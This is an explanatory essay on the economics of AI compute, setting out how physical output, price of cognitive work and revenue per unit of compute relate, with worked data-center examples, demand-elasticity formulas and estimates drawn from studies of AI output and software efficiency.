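# Real output and market revenue per unit of AI compute when the price of cognitive work falls

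## What output, price and revenue per unit of compute mean

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centers, and the companies that operate them sell the work the systems do, such as writing software or reviewing contracts. The stock of these chips is called compute. As companies install more compute and improve the software, the price of a given piece of cognitive work tends to fall. The amount of work a chip does in a year and the money it earns can then move in different directions. A model of AI-driven economic growth needs both figures, because the work adds to what the economy produces and the money helps to pay for more chips.

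Take a data center with 1,000 chips. Each chip reviews 10,000 standard contracts a year, and customers pay $2 per review, so sales come to $20 million. The owner then doubles the chips to 2,000 and runs the same software on all of them. The data center now reviews 20 million contracts a year instead of 10 million, but customers will take that many only at $1 each. Sales are still $20 million. The work has doubled, revenue has not moved, and each chip earns half of what it did. (This supposes that the data center supplies the whole market, or that all its rivals double at the same time. One small seller among many would not move the price.)

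### The measures and their units

*Compute* (C) is the stock of AI computing hardware in use. Data centers mix chips of different speeds, so counting chips is not enough. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip with three times the peak calculating speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as three. A chip's actual performance may differ from its specified peak. The main alternative is to measure the electric power that the data centers can draw, in gigawatts.

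This choice can change the answer. Sarah Friar is the chief financial officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's compute at 0.2, 0.6 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its annualized revenue at $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion. That works out at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt every year. Epoch AI converts the same capacity into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and on that count revenue per unit went from $20,000 to $15,000 to about $12,000. So revenue per unit of compute held steady, or it fell by some 40 percent, depending on the unit. Both are right, since a gigawatt of 2025 chips calculates much faster than a gigawatt of 2023 chips. A modeller has to pick one unit and keep it in every equation. (OpenAI also uses part of this compute for research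 and training, which bring in no sales directly, so compute that serves customers earns more per unit than these figures suggest.)

*Physical output per unit of compute* (a) is the amount of cognitive work of fixed quality that one unit of compute does in a year. In the example it is 10,000 reviews. Multiplying by the stock gives *AI output*, all the cognitive work that AI does in a year:

X = aC

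Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same product to model AI research. "Efficiency" is the task output from one unit of compute on a task that AI can already do, and multiplying it by physical compute gives "effective compute". A separate term, "capability", is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Tadepalli separates the two because the usual growth models add up researchers as if they were interchangeable, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this implausible. The definition of a includes the words "of fixed quality" for the same reason: ten careless contract reviews are not equivalent to one careful review, so a count that mixes them does not measure output.

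The *price of cognitive work* (p) is what buyers pay for one unit of that work, in ordinary consumption goods. In practice that means dollars after a correction for consumer inflation. *Revenue per unit of compute* (r) is what one unit of compute earns in a year from selling its output:

r = pa

Multiplying dollars per review by reviews per chip per year gives dollars per chip per year, which is the unit of r. Total revenue is pX, which equals rC, so anyone with sales figures can check r by dividing total revenue by C. If the two results differ, the usual cause is a mismatch of scope, such as a price for one kind of work and a revenue figure that covers several.

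*Real output* is the quantity of goods and services produced, with the effect of price changes removed. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's national accounts, recommends real figures for showing how output has changed over time, because price changes can obscure changes in output when it is measured in current dollars. The data center's 20 million reviews bring in $20 million at the new price of $1, but they would have brought in $40 million at the old price of $2, so real output has doubled. One common way to calculate real output, which BEA's *Quantity estimates* lists as the deflation method, is to divide spending by a price index. Here the index has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and $20 million divided by 0.5 is $40 million.

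### A cheaper task can go with higher revenue per unit

A falling price is enough to conclude that the hardware earns less only if a has not changed. Each case in the table starts from the same data center and changes one or two things.

| Case | C (chips) | a (reviews per chip) | X (reviews) | p | r | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | $2.00 | $20,000 | $20 million |
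| Twice the chips, same software | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million | $1.00 | $10,000 | $20 million |
| Same chips, software three times as efficient | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 million | $1.00 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| The same, with a steeper price fall | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 million | $0.50 | $15,000 | $15 million |

The price halves in the second and third rows, but revenue per chip halves in one and rises by half in the other. When a is 30,000, revenue per chip falls below its starting level only if the price drops below 67 cents, a third of the starting price.

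Actual prices have fallen much further than that. Sellers of AI usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for its GPT-3 model in June 2020, and by early 2026 buyers could get comparable or better quality for $0.10. This 600-fold fall does not by itself show what happened to r. The price of a task can also fall by less than the price of a token. If a newer system thinks at length and uses ten times as many tokens per contract, the price of a review has fallen only 60-fold. A modeller who takes p from token prices must therefore count a in tokens as well.

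*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year and the efficiency of running models by a factor of about 3. Together these gains cut the compute cost of a fixed workload by a factor of at least four each year. When *C* is measured in H100-equivalents, only the efficiency gain, which comes from software, belongs in *a*. Better hardware already appears in *C* as more H100-equivalents for the same money, so including it in *a* would count it twice.

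*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that in the United States, in both 2024 and 2025, spending on AI compute grew by over 140 percent, raw computing capacity by over 200 percent, and quality-adjusted AI output by over 2,000 percent. As yearly multiples, these are about 2.4, 3 and 21. Output per unit of capacity therefore rose about sevenfold a year (21 divided by 3), and spending per unit of output fell by nearly nine tenths (2.4 divided by 21). Spending per unit of capacity fell by only a fifth (2.4 divided by 3). This is the closest of these measures to r, but an imperfect substitute, because it covers what companies pay for compute and not what they earn with it.

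*Compute rent*, the market price of hiring a unit of compute for a period, is another sign. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that rents on one-year contracts for H100s, which belong to Nvidia's Hopper family of chips, rose 40 percent from their low in October 2025. Before late 2025, most observers had expected Hopper rents to drop considerably as the newer Blackwell chips came into service. Rents rose even though Blackwell chips could by then produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hoppers had a year earlier. The H100 itself had not changed, so a plausible reading is that customers expected an hour on it to earn them more. Rent is still not the same as r, because some customers hire chips to train models that bring in no sales until later, and because a shortage can push rents up on its own.

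### What "constant physical productivity" holds fixed

Many economic models assume that a, the work done per unit of compute, stays constant as the amount of compute, C, grows, so doubling compute doubles the work done. This assumption, called constant physical productivity, holds fixed the AI model, the software that runs it and the kind of task.

The case for it rests on copying. Epoch AI, in an essay on the economics of training a model once and running it many times, writes the output of an AI system as

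f(T, I) = g(T) · I

where T is the compute that went into training the model and I is the compute that runs it. For a given T, doubling I doubles output, because it lets the operator run twice as many copies. Developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. At 40 chips a copy, the data center in the example runs 25 copies before it expands and 50 afterwards, and the 26th copy is identical to the first. A law firm that hires its 26th associate has no such guarantee.

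The essay sets price effects aside here, so the doubling it describes is a doubling of work, and of economic value only if prices stay stable. If buyers value the second 10 million reviews less than the first, p falls but a does not, because the chips still do the same number of reviews. New software or a better model raises a, because each changes something that was held fixed. The next section therefore separates the returns to running more copies from the returns to training.

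*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models how the market value of an AI system's work can fall while the work itself stays the same. Each version of a system has a capability K that is fixed at release, while the best capability available, Ā, keeps growing. The ratio K/Ā measures how the version compares with the best available. When Ā doubles, the ratio halves. The old version can still do everything it could at release, but its owner can charge less because buyers have a better alternative.

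### The reinvestment loop

The gap between work and revenue matters most where AI companies use their sales to buy more compute. Friar describes OpenAI's business as such a cycle, in which compute leads to better models and wider use, use brings in revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of compute. Stripped down, the *reinvestment loop* has four steps:

1. Compute does work. C units produce X = aC, and price plays no part yet.
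2. Companies sell the work. The price p turns X into revenue of pX, or rC.
3. Companies spend part of the revenue on new compute. How many units they get depends on q, the cost of buying and installing one more.
4. The new units go into service. C rises, and the loop returns to its first step.

Suppose the data center's owner spends a quarter of revenue on chips that cost $40,000 each to buy and install. Before the expansion, that is $5 million a year, which buys 125 chips and increases the stock of 1,000 by 12.5 percent. After the expansion, revenue is the same, so the owner again buys 125 chips, but they increase the stock of 2,000 by only 6.25 percent. A modeller who assumed that each chip still earned $20,000 a year would predict 250 new chips, twice the true number, and would carry the error into each later round of purchases.

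Some models leave out the market steps. In a simplified economy that Epoch AI works through, AI systems manufacture chips and add all of them to the stock. Nobody sells anything, so no price can fall, and growth depends only on physical output. Growth in that economy accelerates. The result does not apply to companies that must sell contract reviews before they can buy chips, unless the price of reviews stays steady or q falls with it.

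Real companies also spend money they have not earned. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute while its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing to the company's buildout. Such borrowing adds to the third step, though lenders presumably expect later revenue to repay them.

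### How buyers respond to a lower price

How far the price falls at the second step depends on how buyers respond to price. The *elasticity of demand* (e) is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent and nothing else changes. *The cost-effectiveness of a 20% price discount* analyses a trial in remote Australian communities, where a 20 percent discount led shoppers to buy 13 percent more fruit and vegetables by weight. That is about 0.63 percent more for each percent off the price, so e is about 0.63, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08). Shoppers paid 80 percent of the old price for 113 percent of the old quantity, so the shops' revenue from these foods fell by about a tenth.

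By contrast, *Estimating price and expenditure elasticities for select foods and drinks* puts the price elasticity of bottled water in South Africa at 1.54. Economists often write this number with a minus sign because price and quantity move in opposite directions. If a shop cut the price by 10 percent and sales rose by 15.4 percent, its revenue from bottled water would rise by about 4 percent.

When the price falls, total revenue grows if the elasticity is above one, shrinks if it is below one, and stays level if it is exactly one. The elasticity in the data center example is one, since the price halved when output doubled. With a higher elasticity, the data center's total revenue would have grown, but its revenue per chip would still have fallen, because r is proportional to p when *a* is constant. A higher elasticity only makes that fall smaller.

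So the same data center expansion doubles real output but leaves revenue unchanged. Anyone who builds or judges a model of AI-driven growth then has to decide which measure gives the economy's real growth rate and which shows how much new compute somebody can pay for.

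## Counting the work a unit of compute does

Contract reviews are easy to count because they are similar. Across a whole economy, AI systems also write software, answer medical questions and translate manuals, so measuring physical output per unit of compute (*a*) requires expressing all that work in one unit. The choice of unit largely determines how fast *a* seems to grow.

### Choosing a unit of output

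| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | How much arithmetic the chips can do | Better software, memory, links between chips |
| H100-equivalents | The same arithmetic, in units that match C | The same things |
| Tokens | The amount of text a model reads and writes, which is what sellers charge for | Whether the text is any good, and how much of it a task needs |
| Tasks completed to a fixed standard | Work as a buyer would recognise it | Work that the test leaves out |
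| Human hours replaced | Different kinds of work on one scale | Work that nobody would have paid a person to do |

Operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, measure the input to the work. If a modeller counts both compute and output in H100-equivalents, *a* equals one in every year, and the model leaves out gains from better software.

Counting operations doesn't fully measure even the hardware's capacity, because memory and the connections between chips can also limit speed. A chip that generates text must keep fetching the AI model's parameters from memory, and large models run on many chips that exchange data. Jason Li, in a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that the chip stock's capacity to run agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.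 By those figures, each unit of arithmetic capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, before any improvement in software.

Tokens are a consistent unit as long as the model stays the same. To estimate whether the world is running short of compute, Epoch AI assumes that all the chips serve one model, Kimi K2.6, which makes the tokens comparable. Tokens from different models are not comparable, because the number of tokens per task varies between models.

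Counting tasks instead of tokens avoids giving undeserved credit to a model that charges less per token but writes far more of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It multiplies the number of tokens each AI model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time, then compares the costs of models with similar scores. The result covers only the kind of work in the benchmark.

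Human hours put legal work and programming on one scale, but using them requires measuring how long tasks take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do its test tasks and times them. According to Tadepalli, METR averages only successful attempts and pays bonuses for speed, so its times are probably shorter than an ordinary worker would need. GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, uses experts' own reports of how long the work takes. Both measure the length of a task, which can differ from the number of hours replaced, because an AI system that does a four-hour task replaces four hours only if somebody would otherwise have done it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that planned compute could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked in the same headline whether there was work for them.

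The best choice for most growth models is to measure C in H100-equivalents and output in tasks completed to a fixed standard. Hours are useful when a model adds AI work to human work. Tokens are suited to price data, but token counts need to be converted into tasks before they are used in *a*.

### More copies and more training

As the previous section explained, Epoch AI argues that for a given AI model, twice the compute runs twice as many copies and does twice the work. The second half of its argument concerns the compute used to train the model. Developers can often reduce the compute needed for inference, which means running a trained model, by using more for training. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or teach it to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. They can also train less and use more compute for inference, by letting the model reason at length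 or try a problem several times.

Epoch AI writes this trade-off as

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

where T and I are again training and inference compute, and c measures how well one replaces the other. If c is 1, a developer who cuts training compute to a tenth needs ten times the inference compute to get the same output. Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I · T^c). Output is also proportional to inference compute, so

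f(T, I) = constant × I · T^c

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations for training and the same number for inference, and c is 1. Doubling either one alone doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. Doubling both only doubles total compute, so output per unit of compute, *a*, also doubles. For any c, doubling both multiplies *a* by 2^c.

The value of c is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at around 1. Tadepalli cites an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of 10, which implies a c between 0.5 and 1. In the data center from the previous section, each chip reviewed 10,000 contracts a year. If the developer doubles the training compute along with the number of chips, each chip reviews 20,000 when c is 1, or about 14,000 when c is 0.5. If only the number of chips doubles, each still reviews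 10,000.

The trade-off works only over a limited range, typically a few orders of magnitude, but training and inference can grow together at a roughly constant ratio, so neither has to replace the other without limit. A harder limit is that producing a token must take at least about one operation. If *a* kept rising with every doubling of compute, the operations per token would eventually fall below that floor. A model that used a trillion operations per token could halve the number about 40 times before reaching it, but Epoch AI expects the gains to end when further training no longer improves performance on the task, which could happen much sooner. Epoch AI therefore concludes that output grows faster than compute for some number of doublings.

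Because Epoch AI leaves price effects out of the argument, I · T^c describes AI output (X) and cannot be used to measure revenue. If demand has an elasticity of one, as in the data center example, quadrupling output cuts the price to a quarter of its previous level and leaves revenue unchanged.

### Estimating AI output for the United States

Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure both compute and output for a whole country. They started with electricity use because, for a given mix of chips, computing rises in proportion to power use. To calculate how many hours each type of chip ran, they used its power rating, its share of the installed stock and projections of data centers' electricity use.

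Epoch AI uses much the same relation in reverse, to estimate the peak power that a group of chips needs:

power = rating per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The factor of 1.82 allows for the other equipment in the servers, such as storage and network switches. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. With both factors, a 700-watt chip in a building with a PUE of 1.2 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supports roughly 650,000 such chips.

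Korinek and McKelvey then multiplied the hours by hourly rents to get spending. Many companies own their chips and pay no rent, so this figure is imputed from what the chips would have cost to rent. For each type of chip, they took the lowest contract rate available and applied it to every year.

Korinek and McKelvey checked their estimate against a second one based on worldwide chip sales, and the two agreed after an adjustment for geography. Their American figures show growth of about 3.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's separate worldwide figures are similar. It estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that the stock roughly tripled in 2025.

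Next, Korinek and McKelvey had to divide the compute between inference and training. They assumed an equal split based on anecdotal accounts, because companies publish very little about this.

Korinek and McKelvey needed a price index for work of constant quality to convert spending on inference into a quantity of work. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to many companies' models. The data group the models into tiers by test performance and record the lowest price per million tokens in each tier. They used these prices to build a chained Fisher index, which compares each month with the one before. It is the geometric mean of two indexes, one weighted by the earlier month's purchases and one by the later month's. A new tier enters the index only in the month after it first appears, when there is an earlier price to compare it with, so the launch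 of an expensive new model does not register as a price rise.

On this index, the price of a token fell by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But models' responses to benchmark questions lengthened by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so a customer needed more tokens for the same answer. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so the final index, which serves as the deflator for inference, fell 16-fold a year, or about 94 percent.

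Training needed a different measure because developers do not sell training by the token. Korinek and McKelvey used an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Each unit of training compute therefore does nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

The results for 2024 were a rise of 3,798 percent in inference output and 782 percent in training output. Weighting the two equally gives a 2,290 percent rise in overall AI production, and the figure for 2025 is almost the same.

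The estimate of production growth depends on how the two growth rates are averaged. The 2,290 percent figure is their simple average, which makes production 23.9 times as large as the year before. A Fisher index of the same two figures, with equal spending shares in both years, would make it about 18.5 times as large, which is more than a fifth lower.

### Output and spending per H100-equivalent

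Dividing these totals by the compute stock gives the figures that a growth model needs:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |
| Spending per H100-equivalent | $33,900 | $26,500 | $20,500 |
| Quality-adjusted production, compared with the year before | – | 23.9 times | 23.7 times |
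| The same, per H100-equivalent | – | 7.7 times | 7.6 times |

Over the two years, spending per unit of compute fell by nearly 40 percent, while quality-adjusted output per unit rose about 58-fold, or roughly 7.5-fold a year.

Spending per unit fell only because the mix of chips changed, since Korinek and McKelvey held the rent of each type of chip constant. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and counts as one H100-equivalent, while a new chip rents for $4 and counts as three. A fleet of 100 old chips costs $2 an hour per unit. If the owner replaces half of them with new chips, the fleet costs $300 an hour and supplies 200 units, or $1.50 per unit. The cost per unit falls by a quarter, although neither rent has changed. Measuring how compute rents changed therefore requires data from actual rental contracts.

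The same study contains a figure that looks like revenue. Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that imports electricity and labor, and they calculate the island's GDP. For 2025 they add $109.6 billion of training, which they treat as investment, to $164.4 billion of AI services. They then subtract $11.9 billion for power and $11.3 billion for labor. The result, nominal "AI GDP", is about $250 billion. (How much of the real growth in AI output would appear in American GDP is a separate matter, which depends on what other industries do with the work.)

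Korinek and McKelvey calculated the figure for AI services from inference spending, not from companies' sales. They multiplied that spending by 1.5 to allow for the sellers' margin, based on data about AI companies. Dividing the $164.4 billion by the compute stock would give a figure in the units of revenue per unit of compute (*r*). But the markup is the same every year, so this figure would fall at exactly the same rate as spending per unit and would provide no separate evidence about *r*.

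### Comparing estimates of software progress

The 7.5-fold rise averages two very different numbers. For training, output per H100-equivalent rises about 2.8-fold a year. For inference, the price of the work falls 16-fold while the cost of an H100-equivalent falls only 1.28-fold, so work per unit rises 12.5-fold. If X in a model means the work that AI companies sell, the inference figure is relevant. It is also harder to believe, because direct estimates of software progress are much lower.

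Gundlach and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would choose among those. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year for competition mathematics problems.

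These are price changes, so they include cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so competition should keep their prices near cost. They then divided by the annual improvement in hardware, a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4. This left an annual efficiency gain of 3.2-fold on GPQA Diamond, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and 3.3-fold on the mathematics problems. The choice of sample matters even more than this uncertainty. When they included every open-weight model, the GPQA Diamond estimate dropped to a factor of 0.85 a year, which would mean that efficiency had slightly worsened.

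Tadepalli (October 2026) combines this result with three estimates from training, giving it half the weight and each of the others a sixth. Tadepalli states the rates in logarithms, which convert to the following yearly multiples:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
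| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8.0 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 | none reported |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

*From AGI to ASI* cites a later estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold a year. The nearly threefold gain that Korinek and McKelvey used for training is therefore well within the current range, but their 12.5-fold figure for inference is above it.

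The low estimate in the table, 1.1, comes from experiments that retrained older AI model designs with and without certain innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at a small scale, around 10^15 operations, all the innovations tested together improved efficiency only about 7.9-fold over designs from the early 2010s. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the field over roughly the same period. Much of the difference arises because several innovations help more in larger training runs. Past efficiency gains may therefore be a poor guide to a scenario where training compute stops growing.

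There is also a risk of counting the same gain twice. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, one way developers convert training compute into cheaper inference. Epoch AI's T^c already covers that conversion. Multiplying I · T^c by a further threefold gain each year will therefore overstate *a*, unless the part of the gain that came from larger training runs is removed first.

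Price data give faster rates. Epoch AI put the fall in the price of AI at 13-fold over the year to September 2026. The table shows what happens to Korinek and McKelvey's 2024 results if other estimates replace their price index and everything else stays the same:

| Yearly fall in the price of inference | Rise in inference work per H100-equivalent | Rise in all AI production per H100-equivalent |
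|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (lower figure from Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.9 times | 3.4 times |
| 10-fold (their upper figure) | 7.9 times | 5.3 times |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 10.2 times | 6.5 times |
| 16-fold (Korinek and McKelvey) | 12.5 times | 7.7 times |

At any of these rates, *a* rises several-fold a year and real output grows much faster than spending. The size of the gap is much less certain. For software alone, a reasonable central assumption is about threefold a year, and the higher rates can be used to test how much the model's conclusions depend on that assumption.

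### What can distort the count

#### Test scores and value to buyers

All these measures hold quality constant by holding a test score constant. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, objects that a 2,000 percent rise in quality-adjusted output does not make AI tools worth 2,000 percent more to their users, because extra speed and power may be valuable up to a point and then matter little. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain.

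Part of this objection concerns p, not *a*. The count itself is wrong when a model passes the test but cannot do the job. Epoch AI suggests that the rapid fall in costs may be partly an artifact of benchmarks, because small distilled models do disproportionately well on them and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. In November 2026, Epoch AI also reported that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on tasks from its own work, although two of them led its capabilities index.

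Tests built from realistic work are an improvement. In a February 2026 report listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham concluded that progress on such tests will correlate with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for success on them to indicate full automation. A modeller can count only the work a buyer accepts, and subtract the time people spend checking and correcting it. If a system drafts 100 reviews and a lawyer has to redo 30, the output is at most 70 reviews.

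#### Tokens and tasks that change

The correction for longer responses uses a single average from benchmark questions. Customers may have shifted toward tasks that need far more text, such as programming with agents, or may use an expensive model for work that a cheaper one could do.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any given score fell. In their example, the price of inference falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times as much. A chip then completes more tasks at last year's standard, so the fixed-quality measure of *a* rises, but the number of tasks it completes can still fall if buyers insist on this year's standard.

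The estimated rate at which prices fall also depends on the performance standard a modeller chooses. Epoch AI estimated in earlier work that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found a narrower range on GPQA Diamond, from 1.7-fold for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest.

#### Changing margins

Korinek and McKelvey combined spending on compute, which is a cost, with an index of the prices customers pay. This method gives the right quantity only if sellers' margins stay the same. If the price falls 16-fold while competition reduces it from twice sellers' cost to 1.5 times, their cost has fallen only 12-fold. Inference output has then grown about 29-fold, but the method gives a figure of 39-fold.

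Korinek and McKelvey think margins were probably stable, because the available evidence shows they are positive but modest, though they say they have limited information about companies' margins. The results for mathematics problems are a reason for some caution, because prices across all models fell 11.7-fold a year, against 4.7-fold for open-weight models alone, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to competition.

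Posted prices are another weak point. The Federal Reserve (2026) left a price series out of its July note on AI indicators because most pricing is proprietary and posted rates may not match what large companies pay under contract.

#### Software gains credited to chips

Compute and software both improved quickly in 2024 and 2025, so their effects on output are easy to confuse. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, compute grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and AI production grew 23.9-fold. Production grew faster than compute because software and models also improved, which raised the output of chips that were already installed. A curve fitted to those two numbers alone would attribute all the growth to compute. It would imply that production rises with compute to the power 2.8, so that doubling the number of chips multiplies output by seven, when the added chips by themselves would only double it.

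Running the same model on the same chip with each new version of the serving software isolates the gain from software, and running the same model and software on a newer chip isolates the gain from hardware. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a benchmark that makes such comparisons possible because it continuously tests hundreds of chips with several widely used software packages.

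The distinction matters most when a model is used to estimate what would happen if companies bought fewer chips. The data center with 1,000 chips completes 10,000 reviews per chip, or 10 million in total. If software triples each chip's output over the next year, the total rises to 30 million with no new chips and to 60 million if the owner doubles the number of chips. A model that attributes the whole sixfold rise to the new chips would predict no growth without them and would overstate what the next purchase will add.

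## Deriving revenue per unit of compute from demand

The amount of work a unit of compute does has been rising several-fold a year, but its revenue also depends on demand. A demand curve gives the quantity of work buyers would buy at each price. Together with the amount of work for sale, it determines the price (*p*) and therefore the revenue per unit of compute (*r*).

### The constant-elasticity formulas

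The easiest demand curve to work with has the same elasticity *e* at every price:

X = D · p^(−e)

D is the size of demand. If D doubles, buyers take twice as much work at any given price. Solving for the price gives

p = (D/X)^(1/e)

Two assumptions turn this into a formula for revenue. All the chips run at full capacity, so the quantity for sale is X = aC, and the price settles at the level where buyers take all of it. Multiplying p by X, and then p by a, gives

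total revenue = D^(1/e) · (aC)^(1−1/e)

r = D^(1/e) · a^(1−1/e) · C^(−1/e)

If D and *a* stay fixed, the price is proportional to X^(−1/e), revenue per unit of compute to C^(−1/e), and total revenue to C^(1−1/e). The exponent −1/e is negative for every finite elasticity, so revenue per unit of compute falls as compute grows. It stays constant only if demand is perfectly elastic, meaning buyers take any quantity at the going price. Total revenue grows with compute only if *e* is above one.

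The owner of one small data center faces almost perfectly elastic demand, so they can safely expect the next chip to earn as much as the last one. A growth model that multiplies today's *r* by future compute wrongly assumes that this also holds for the whole industry.

### Ten times the compute

Suppose the data center from the first section, which again supplies the whole market, grows from 1,000 chips to 10,000 and keeps the same software. It now does 100 million reviews a year instead of 10 million. The multiples in brackets compare each figure with its starting value.

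| Elasticity | Price per review | Total revenue | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $2.00 | $20 million | $20,000 |
| 0.5 | $0.02 | $2 million (0.1) | $200 (0.01) |
| 1 | $0.20 | $20 million (1) | $2,000 (0.1) |
| 2 | $0.63 | $63 million (3.16) | $6,300 (0.316) |
| Infinite | $2.00 | $200 million (10) | $20,000 (1) |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall to a hundredth of its original level before buyers will take ten times as many reviews. With an elasticity of 2, total revenue more than triples, but revenue per chip still falls to less than a third of what it was.

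Two details of the arithmetic matter over changes this large. An elasticity calculated as a ratio of percentages works only for small price changes. For larger ones, the formulas need a ratio of logarithms:

e = ln(X₂/X₁) / ln(p₁/p₂)

In the Australian trial from the first section, a 20 percent discount raised purchases by 13 percent. The ratio of these rounded percentages is 0.65, but the ratio of the corresponding logarithmic changes is 0.55.

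The elasticity may also change along the way. Suppose it is 2 while the data center grows from 1,000 chips to 3,162, and 0.5 from there to 10,000. Total revenue first rises by 78 percent and then drops to 56 percent of its starting level. The average of the two elasticities is 1.25, which would wrongly predict that revenue grows by 58 percent. The formulas contain 1/e, so 1/e is what a modeller should average. Here that gives 1.25, or an elasticity of 0.8, and the right answer. (The average has to give equal weight to equal proportional increases in output, as these two steps are.)

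### Better software can raise or lower revenue per chip

Now suppose the owner keeps the original 1,000 chips, and better software lets each do 30,000 reviews a year instead of 10,000. Output triples and the price falls, just as if the owner had tripled the number of chips, but the revenue is divided among 1,000 chips instead of 3,000. Revenue per chip rises to about $34,600 if *e* is 2, stays at $20,000 if *e* is 1, and drops to about $6,700 if *e* is 0.5.

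The first section had two cases with this same threefold gain. In one, the price fell to $1.00, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.6, so revenue per chip rose. In the other, the price fell to $0.50, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8, so revenue per chip fell.

If compute grows tenfold and software efficiency threefold, revenue per chip falls to about $11,000 with a demand elasticity of 2, $2,000 with an elasticity of 1, and $67 with an elasticity of 0.5. The software gains offset part of the loss from extra chips when elasticity is 2 and add to it when elasticity is 0.5.

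The price of a single product can fall much faster than software improves. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* reports that work on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. If the whole saving came from using less chip time per token, *a* rose by a quarter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) reports price cuts on July 30 of 80 percent for the Luna version and 20 percent for Terra. With that gain in *a*, revenue from a fully used chip would stay the same on Terra (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) but fall to a quarter of its previous level on Luna (0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25), unless other savings made up the difference.

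### How fast demand must grow

So far D has stayed fixed, but demand for AI work is growing as well. Setting the change in *r* to zero shows how fast D has to grow to keep revenue per unit of compute constant:

growth multiple of D = (growth multiple of C) × (growth multiple of a)^(1−e)

Compute roughly tripled each year in Korinek and McKelvey's US figures, and threefold a year is a reasonable central assumption for software gains. At those rates, demand has to grow 5.2-fold a year to keep *r* constant if *e* is 0.5, and threefold if *e* is 1. If *e* is 2, demand doesn't have to grow, because the gain from software exactly offsets the loss from extra chips. If demand did not grow, *r* would fall in one year to a third of its level if *e* is 1, and to one twenty-seventh if *e* is 0.5.

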